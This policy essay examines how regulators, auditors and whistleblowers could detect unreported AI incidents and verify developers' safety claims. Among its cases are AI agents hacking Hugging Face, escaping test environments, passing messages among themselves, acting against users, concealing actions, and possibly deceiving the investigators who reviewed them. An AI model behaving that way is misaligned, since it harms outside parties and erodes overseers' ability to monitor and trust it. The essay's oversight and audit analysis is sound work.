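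Even a flawless safety case cannot determine how much risk the public should accept. If the developer also chooses that level, it is still judging its own work, though the safety case makes its judgment easier to see. A legislature could set the level in terms of harm, as aviation regulators do, and leave the developer to argue that its model meets it. With today's evidence, few developers could prove a very low probability of disaster, so a strict limit might block most frontier releases. Lawmakers who find that too restrictive would have to openly accept a higher risk, a decision they now leave to the companies.

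## How unreported incidents could be found

Officials rely mostly on developers to tell them what goes wrong in practice, and a duty to report is hard to audit. If a developer files no reports for a year, it may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or chosen not to report them.

Outsiders cannot tell these possibilities apart. While its agents were attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI reported nothing because it did not know about the hack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

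Nobody knows how many incidents remain hidden. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at frontier developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. This is a guess, but the researchers work at the companies that should have the records.

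### From an event to a report

An authority hears about an incident from the developer only if the incident leaves a trace, someone notices it, someone links it to a model, the developer judges that it meets the reporting threshold, and the developer files a report. An auditor can check different evidence at each step.

| Step | How an incident can drop out | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
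| Trace | The developer records too little or deletes the record | Whether a harmless planted violation appears in the logs |
| Notice | The monitoring software misses it, or nobody reads the alert | How many planted violations staff notice, and how long alerts wait |
| Attribution | The victim cannot tell whose model it was, and the developer does not search its logs | Whether the developer can match a victim's times and network addresses to its own agents |
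| Judgement | Staff decide that it falls below the threshold | The written reasons for a sample of these decisions |
| Report | The company knows that it must report and does not | The developer's internal incident list, compared with the authority's register |

In an invented example, 100 reportable incidents happen at a company in a year. Ninety leave a usable trace, staff notice 45, they link 36 to a model, they judge 27 to be reportable, and the company files 24 reports. If the company filed every incident its staff judged reportable, the authority would receive three more reports. If staff instead noticed 72 of the 90 traces and the rates at the later steps stayed the same, it would receive about 14 more. Only three of the 76 missing reports were lost at the filing step, so a regulator that treated every missing report as a cover-up would overlook the reasons most of them are missing.

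Auditors can plant violations to test whether incidents are missed because they aren't logged or because staff don't notice them. An auditor could have a harmless agent try to reach a forbidden server 50 times, without telling the monitoring team when. If the logs contain all 50 attempts but staff notice only 30, the fault is in the monitoring. The test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the auditor thought of, so a bad score is stronger evidence that monitoring is poor than a good score is that monitoring is adequate.

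Monitoring deserves this attention because people do little of it. According to CyberScoop, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because there is so much data to sift through.

Attributing an unexplained attack requires cooperation between companies. An authority could send the attack's times, network addresses and methods to every frontier developer and require each one to search its logs and certify the result. After the Hugging Face breach, such a request might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner. Each developer would also have signed a statement, and a regulator can prove that a statement is false more easily than that a company failed to notice an incident.

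### Records kept before anything goes wrong

Auditors can examine only the records that somebody has kept, and some may be gone by the time anyone looks for them, as recital (j) of the EU's Code of Practice recognises. For example, Wijk and colleagues report that on 6 July OpenAI replaced an internal software store that agents had been misusing, in order to fix a security problem. The switch destroyed evidence because, by OpenAI's own account, it erased the messages the agents had left there.

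Under the Code's rules on incident records (Measures 9.1 to 9.4), a signatory that lacks some required facts when it reports an incident must say so in the report. An auditor can then see which gaps the signatory admitted and whether it later filled them.

The Code's five-year retention rule covers only relevant information that a signatory gathers in carrying out its commitment on serious incidents. If nobody has noticed an incident, the signatory may not regard the raw logs as relevant, and it could delete them after a month without clearly breaking the rule. Recital (j) supports keeping more, but it doesn't specify which logs or for how long. A minimum retention period for all logs of agents' activity would close this gap, though storing them would be expensive.

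Two other parts of the Code would help an auditor. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and show them to the AI Office on request. They must also review their own compliance at least once a year after releasing a model, and list any times they did not follow their framework, with the reasons. If a company with several public incidents listed none, an auditor would have reason to ask why.

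The most detailed US advice on records is the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten practices in five stages. The last column of the table lists evidence that a developer following the practices could show an auditor.

| Stage | Practices | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach; set severity scores, run drills and open a channel for outsiders' reports | A severity scale that predates the incident; records of drills and complaints |
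| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | Alerts, and test results for the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence; stop the activity | Tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agents' actions and an analysis of the root cause |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | A list of changes, and the name of the executive who approved the restart |
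| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public | Dated notices to compare with the logs |

The severity scale may be the most useful item for checking whether a company has met its reporting duty. If the company has already put in writing that any unauthorised access to an outside server is "high severity", its staff will find it harder to call such an event trivial when one occurs.

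The practices can also conflict. The agencies recommend single-use computing environments where possible, partly so that agents cannot leave messages for one another. But discarding an environment also discards the evidence inside, unless the developer has already copied the logs elsewhere. Some of the activity records from the Hugging Face incident proved unreliable, so an auditor should also consult records that the agents cannot access, such as those of a victim or a network provider.

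### Reports from victims and the public

A victim's records are valuable because the developer doesn't control them. The Code requires signatories to publicise direct incident-reporting channels only "if available", so it does not clearly require a company to create one. The federal guidance recommends creating one for affected third parties.

An auditor could test a company's complaint channel by sending in a realistic complaint and measuring how long it takes to reach an engineer who can search the logs. The auditor could also check how many of a year's complaints led to an entry in the incident list. If 30 website owners complained about strange automated activity and the company investigated only two of the complaints, a low incident count would be weak evidence that few incidents had occurred.

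Victims can report only what they recognise. The owner of a small website may see a burst of odd traffic and blame an ordinary bot. The public will also send in many mistaken reports, because people tend to suspect AI when software malfunctions. Public reports are better at revealing intrusions into outside systems than incidents that stayed within the developer.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the best source for events that stay inside the company, especially if managers recognised an incident and chose not to report it.

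LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California law protects such employees in two ways. Any employee may tell the authorities about a suspected violation of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents may also report a danger that involves no violation, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk.

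A marketing manager who learns that her company hid an injury caused by a runaway agent is therefore protected. So is a safety engineer who reasonably believes that a model is about to help terrorists make a nerve agent. A contractor who discovers the same danger while testing the model generally is not, though one who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court that she is an employee. Outside evaluation firms are not protected either. This is a serious gap, because developers often use contractors and outside firms to look for dangerous behaviour.

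The narrow definition of an incident also weakens the protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who reports the theft of a model's weights may not be reporting a violation, because SB 53 doesn't require the company to disclose a theft that has injured nobody. The law would still protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had broken it. If her job includes managing such risks, she could instead argue that the theft created a catastrophic danger, but few people would want to risk their careers on either argument.

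Lawmakers narrowed these rules in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. It compared the final law, SB 53, with federal laws for aviation, road vehicles and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard before somebody gets hurt. SB 53 does protect safety staff who warn of a catastrophic danger in advance, so the newspaper overstates the gap when it describes the law as offering no protection before harm occurs, but its description is true of many smaller dangers that break no law.

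Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower rule. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which also wanted to protect their trade secrets. But SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to act, none of whom needs to make a company's secrets public. His concern would be more persuasive if the law protected leaks to newspapers.

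The penalties are weak too. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, 1% of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a greater threat, because the employee can seek damages and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But staff may have much more to lose than a salary, and SB 53 does not address losses like those William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described to a Senate committee in 2024. He said departing employees stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

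Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and brief the board every quarter. An auditor could compare these briefings with the incident list. A concern that appears in the briefings but never reached the people who decide whether to report incidents would be worth investigating.

Because the reports are confidential, an employee may not know whether the company has filed one. LawAI expects this uncertainty to give companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, so that employees don't go to the Attorney General needlessly.

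Whistleblowers have somewhat better protection outside California. New York relies on an existing law that covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and a danger to one person can be enough. In the EU, a directive on whistleblowers also protects contractors and the whistleblower's relatives. Under the Code, a company with a healthy risk culture tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who informs authorities about systemic risks. These protections do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law.

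### What outside investigators could see at OpenAI

Outside investigators with enough access can look for events that a developer missed or misunderstood. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which agents tried to hide what they had done. The report drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones.

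The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows what access a developer may grant when no law sets the terms. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. OpenAI chose the period they would investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. It also left out earlier misbehaviour in training and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

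OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. The investigators kept the right to describe the general terms of their work and to say whether important material was missing. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their text noted it. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

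The table compares this access with what METR says a thorough investigation needs.

| What METR asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries that OpenAI extracted for them, with no direct access to its systems |
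| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

This established much about what the agents did, but it could not show when OpenAI's staff should have noticed, how they judged the event or whether they reported it properly, which are the most important questions for a reporting duty. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

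The data a company chooses to provide can also shape the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 that matched a simple search for use of the message board. They significantly expanded and revised their report as the data improved. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to publish a much weaker account.

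The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and acknowledged that they could not rule out deliberate deception. A legal power to investigate, which GovAI's brief favours for the most serious cases, would improve access but would not solve this problem.

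### Estimating what nobody has seen

Comparing two records can show how much each one misses. The investigators at OpenAI picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched their transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check could not reveal agents that communicated only by other means, because both records concerned the same board.

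A method called capture-recapture estimates how many events are missing from both records. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a later catch is marked.

In an invented example, a developer logs 40 incidents in a year and outside researchers find 25, of which 10 are also in the developer's log. The developer has therefore caught 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all incidents, its own 40 must be 40% of the total, which is 40 ÷ 0.40 = 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

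40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

Together, the two groups have seen 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 45 that neither group has seen. Because the overlap is only 10 incidents, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and a rough 95% range for the total is 60 to 140.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the developer is equally likely to log an incident whether or not outsiders find it. This is doubtful for AI incidents, because everyone can easily spot a noisy attack that crashes a website, while both groups may miss a quiet one. The next table divides the same totals into noisy and quiet incidents.

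| | Noisy | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Logged by the developer | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Found by both | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The formula still gives 100, but the true number is 200, and no one saw 145 of the incidents. When the same incidents are easy for both groups to find, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

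The estimate can also be too high. If the developer mostly watches its internal tests and outsiders mostly watch public websites, they will rarely find the same incidents, and the small overlap will inflate the estimate. Poor matching has the same effect, for instance if the two groups describe one break-in so differently that an analyst counts it twice.

For frontier models, the estimate is more likely to be too low, partly because the two searches influence each other. The Code requires signatories to search public sources for incidents, so a developer will add outsiders' discoveries to its log. This is good practice, but it increases the overlap between the searches, which lowers the estimate. An auditor should therefore use the log as it stood before the outsiders published.

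A regulator could use a high estimate of unreported incidents to decide which developer to inspect first, or to show that a company's claim to catch nearly every incident is implausible. It could not fine a company over 45 incidents that nobody can identify.

### Sampling the decisions not to report

Some unreported incidents are easier to find because the developer has already examined them and decided they fell below the threshold. An auditor can reread a sample of these decisions.

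If a developer made 400 such decisions in a year, the auditor might draw 60 at random and find that 3 were clearly wrong. That 5% rate suggests about 20 wrong decisions among the 400. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or from 4 to 56 decisions, but even 4 would justify a closer look.

An auditor who read a purely random sample would waste time on obvious cases. It would be better to read every decision that the developer's staff disputed or that involved an outside organisation, and a random sample of the rest. The auditor must choose the sample, because the developer could leave out embarrassing cases.

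Each entry should include the facts known at the time, the reason for not reporting, the name of the person who decided and a date that nobody can alter. The auditor can then distinguish a reasonable decision that later facts proved wrong from an excuse the company wrote after a journalist asked about the incident. Borderline cases need their own category, because careful lawyers could disagree about whether a false log demonstrates increased catastrophic risk.

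The AI Office could probably already ask for these records under the Code's rule on key decisions. The rule does not mention decisions about reporting, but the Code makes information about serious incidents part of risk assessment.

Sampling from the list of written decisions won't find events that were left off it. A manager who wants to hide an event will leave it off the list rather than write a weak justification. The auditor should also pick 100 raw alerts and complaints at random and trace each one to a decision, much as the investigators at OpenAI traced messages to transcripts. If 20 of them have no matching decision, the list of 400 written decisions is incomplete.

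### Safe harbours for early reports

Audits make an authority more likely to discover a hidden incident. A safe harbour, which protects a company that reports early and candidly, makes it cheaper to disclose one. In California, a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. If reporting would cost it $300,000 in legal fees and lost business, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty for silence is at most $100,000. A company that considered only these costs would stay silent unless the chance of discovery were above 30%. If a safe harbour halved the cost of reporting, that threshold would fall to 15%.

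Real companies also have to consider the scandal from a failed cover-up, which could cost far more than $1 million. But the example shows that audits and safe harbours work better together, because a company that expects never to be caught gains little from a safe harbour.

The protection could shield a company from penalties for the events described in its report, provided that the company filed within days of noticing them, preserved the evidence and warned anyone affected. It should not cover deliberate misconduct, or a company that reports only after learning that a journalist or whistleblower has the story. Injured people should still be able to seek compensation.

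Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A true safe harbour would also have to specify which penalties the authority gives up.

Even with a generous safe harbour, developers cannot report incidents that nobody noticed. Lawmakers could address this by offering the protection only to developers that keep adequate logs and pass tests of whether they detect planted violations. But a company that had neglected its monitoring would then have no protection when it discovered a serious incident, and might be tempted to hide it. Reducing the penalty for such companies would probably work better than giving them no protection.

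## Who checks evaluations and mitigations

An auditor who suspects that a company misses incidents can plant a harmless violation and see whether anyone notices. Safety tests and safeguards are harder to audit, because a developer can do everything it promised and still be wrong about its model.

### Three questions an auditor may answer

- Did the developer follow its own framework?
- Was the framework adequate?
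- Is the developer's conclusion about the model true?

Consider a developer whose framework treats any score below 80% on a multiple-choice hacking quiz as safe, and whose model scored 70%. To check whether the company followed its framework, an auditor needs the framework, the test records and proof that the company released the version it tested. An ordinary audit firm could do this check in a few days.

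To judge whether the framework was adequate, the auditor also has to know how attackers work and what better tests exist. A security expert would quickly see that a quiz is weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network. The expert would need the company's unpublished methods, but could do most of the work without access to the model.

To find out whether a model is safe, testers need good tools, a lot of computing power, a version of the model without safeguards, and the skill to bring out its full ability. They also need to know enough about its training to judge whether it behaves differently in tests.

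The ranking has exceptions. For example, nobody could have learned from Anthropic's documents that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors, so an auditor would have needed access to the live systems to check the company's promise about those filters.

An auditor can also give different answers to the three questions about the same model. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR objected that the company had relied on a small, badly framed survey about internal use of the model and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research.

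The August report produced a different split. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If an auditor had published only a verdict of "low risk", readers would not have learned from it that the models may have crossed that threshold.

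### The AI Office's powers and first steps

The AI Office can pursue all three questions, at least on paper. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers:

- **Article 91:** demand technical documentation, model reports and other information.
- **Article 92:** evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or after the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
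- **Article 93:** require a provider to comply with its obligations, add mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

In the quiz case, the Office could demand the test records, have experts try to break into a replica network with the model's help, and then restrict sales until the company had better safeguards. A provider that refuses to hand over documents or give access risks a fine.

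The Office may start with a "structured dialogue" instead. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. A binding promise to rerun weak tests within a month would probably protect the public better than a fine after years of litigation. But such a settlement may never establish whether the original tests were adequate, so other developers would learn little from it.

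Staffing is the main constraint. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit overseeing models with systemic risk was small, and that the supply of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

If the Office repeated a provider's tests, with five people spending 20 business days on each of the Code's four listed risks, one model would take 5 × 20 × 4 = 400 working days, or roughly two people's work for a year. Testing 20 models a year would occupy about 40 people, not counting the staff needed to review safety frameworks and respond to companies' lawyers. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). They should help with the hardest cases, but the Office will still have to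 choose which models to test.

So far, that choice seems to have depended on public incidents. In August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the agents that had broken into outside organisations. An investigation followed, but the Office does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

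Four months is a short time for such a case. The Commission began enforcing its rules for very large online platforms in 2023 and opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The bigger concern is that incidents are a poor guide to which developers test badly. Christoph describes an alternative in which the Office asks every signatory to show how it is meeting the Code, so that gaps are found before they become accepted practice. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed ones. Routine requests like these would need far fewer people than testing every model, and they might catch the quiz before anyone was hacked.

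### "Trust but verify" in the states

Developers write all the frameworks, risk assessment summaries and incident reports that California receives. SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to inspect a company's records or test its models. The Attorney General can investigate, as he is doing after the Hugging Face breach, but only if he has reason to suspect a violation. New York will depend on similar documents, though its new office could write rules requiring more detail.

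*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called for an ethos of "trust but verify", and SB 53 grew out of that idea. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but say that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

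*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects more bluntly that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is an accurate reading of the law's text. If the quiz company had never run its quiz and had made up the 70%, the false score could stay on its website for years unless an employee spoke up.

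California has since begun to set up a system of independent AI auditing. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a class of "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state has until January 2028 to certify the verification organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 813 describes two kinds of audit, one of a model's compliance with state law and the other against an "advanced safety standard". The first could show whether a developer had followed its framework, and the second could assess whether its evaluations and mitigations were adequate, if someone writes a good standard.

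When Newsom signed the two laws, he left open whether developers would have to use these auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on whether to require them and on what should count as an adequate audit.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have moved faster than the states. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. It explained that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders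 see the evidence and report their conclusions.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Embedded in the company, within agreed limits |
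| Scope | Assessing the risks from Anthropic's models and practices | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Who pays | Donors fund METR; Anthropic supplies the equipment and workspace | Donors fund METR; it is unclear who pays the others |

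METR is unusual in that developers do not pay it. Its "About" page says that donations fund it, although companies have given it free access to their models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot block publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts more weight on Anthropic's power to require redactions.

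In early November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

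Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, since detailed instructions for speeding up AI research could make the whole field more dangerous. But METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

Access like this can still reveal faults that a regulator could not find by reading a company's documents. METR's *Updates* page records that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

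Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to it. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

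METR's record counts against the charge that it simply approves what it is shown. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and it questioned the company's judgement about a threshold while METR staff were working in Anthropic's building. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad report, and METR's staff know this, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

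### From a dropped audit rule to AB 1

Lawmakers have considered making audits compulsory. SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly independent audit and let the Attorney General see the unredacted report. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this requirement among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. Only Illinois has enacted a yearly audit requirement, and its audits will check whether each company meets its own standards.

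The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from his experts, who want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Johnson (*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

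Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill along these lines, AB 1, on 7 December. The summary in Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out the main changes to SB 53:

- Developers must assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.
- The state assigns embedded evaluators to large developers.
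- Reportable incidents include losses of control like those of the summer, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk.
- The Office of Emergency Services can issue emergency orders.

Those orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *RTFB* (2026) that AB 1 also lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk.

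AB 1 would cover more companies than SB 53. The model with 400 billion parameters that is too small for SB 53 would fall under AB 1. The bill would also define a large developer by spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, instead of by revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending would have to accept a state-assigned evaluator, although it is too small to need a framework under SB 53.

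A deadline of 24 hours after OpenAI discovered the evidence of the Hugging Face breach on 20 July would have expired on 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach. The deadline would have made the report compulsory without making it any earlier.

AB 1 is a bill that neither house has voted on yet. Attorney General Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor it, and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it. Congress could also block it. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

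Critics doubt that compulsory verification can work. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, warns that overseeing AI may be impossible or too expensive, and that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. Cost is a weak objection for companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research. The risk of outdated rules is a stronger objection, and is a reason to put test methods in regulations that an agency can revise quickly.

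A sensible law could phase in different kinds of audit. Auditors could already check whether developers follow their frameworks, since this mostly requires records and access to live systems. Mandatory judgments about whether a framework is adequate or a model is safe will be less reliable until there are better standards and more people who can apply them. That is a reason to start with a handful of the largest developers, as AB 1 does, but it doesn't justify waiting until 2030.

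### Weaknesses of audits and proposed remedies

If two auditors in ten are known to be lenient, a developer that picks its own can get a lenient one every time. Random assignment would give it one only a fifth of the time. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that this matters. Factories there used to choose and pay their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

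AB 1 would also have the state assign evaluators. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, could fund the evaluations without giving any company financial leverage over its evaluator. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with those criteria. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Accenture makes money by helping clients use AI.

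That money addresses a shortage of experienced evaluators, however. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and gives technical help to the AI Office, so a blind spot in its methods could affect two leading developers and their regulator at once. The same few experts also move between developers, government and outside groups. Since working on Carnegie's guide, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which will pay for more staff, but training them takes time. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also let a less experienced team check a more experienced one.

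An evaluator who sees how a company trains its models becomes a target for thieves. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's own equipment reduces this danger, but it also lets the company watch them. A 2025 draft of California's AB 1405 restricted auditors' disclosure of confidential information and protected auditors' employees who blow the whistle. SB 1047 would have handled redaction better than today's voluntary arrangements do, because a public official could have read what the company withheld from everyone else.

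Reviews can also lag behind the models being released. METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later, and in the meantime METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. If a developer releases a model every two months, a yearly audit will examine one release in six before customers get it. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training. An audit could also expire when the developer gives the model new tools, retrains it or turns off a safeguard.

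Vague standards are the hardest problem, and more access will not fix them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who helped investigate OpenAI's agents, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic similarly concedes in its Accenture announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

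More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, Johnson reports. Within a year or two, such standards could settle who is independent and what they may publish, but not what level of test performance makes a model safe. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence on that question so that many researchers can debate it and develop better methods. Heavy redaction hinders this because it limits the debate to the few people with access to the full evidence.

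A standard could at least require a safety case whose claims an auditor could refute if they were false. For example, if a developer claims that outside experts could not get working attack code from the released model, an auditor could refute this by getting such code from it.

### What each arrangement can answer

| Arrangement | Did the developer follow its framework? | Was the framework adequate? | Is the conclusion about the model true? |
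|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, by demanding documents | Yes, though "state of the art" leaves room for dispute | Yes in law, but it has the staff for only a few models |
| California, SB 53 | Only if a tip, an incident or a suspicion prompts an investigation | No, unless the developer misled the public | Rarely, since no agency has a routine right to test models |
| New York, from 2027 | Much as in California | Only whether it is detailed enough | Rarely |
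| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Yes, once a year | No, because auditors apply the company's own standards | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, while Anthropic allows access | It can publish an opinion but cannot order changes | Partly, and readers may not see the main evidence |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within each agreed scope | They can publish opinions but cannot order changes | Partly, within each agreed scope |
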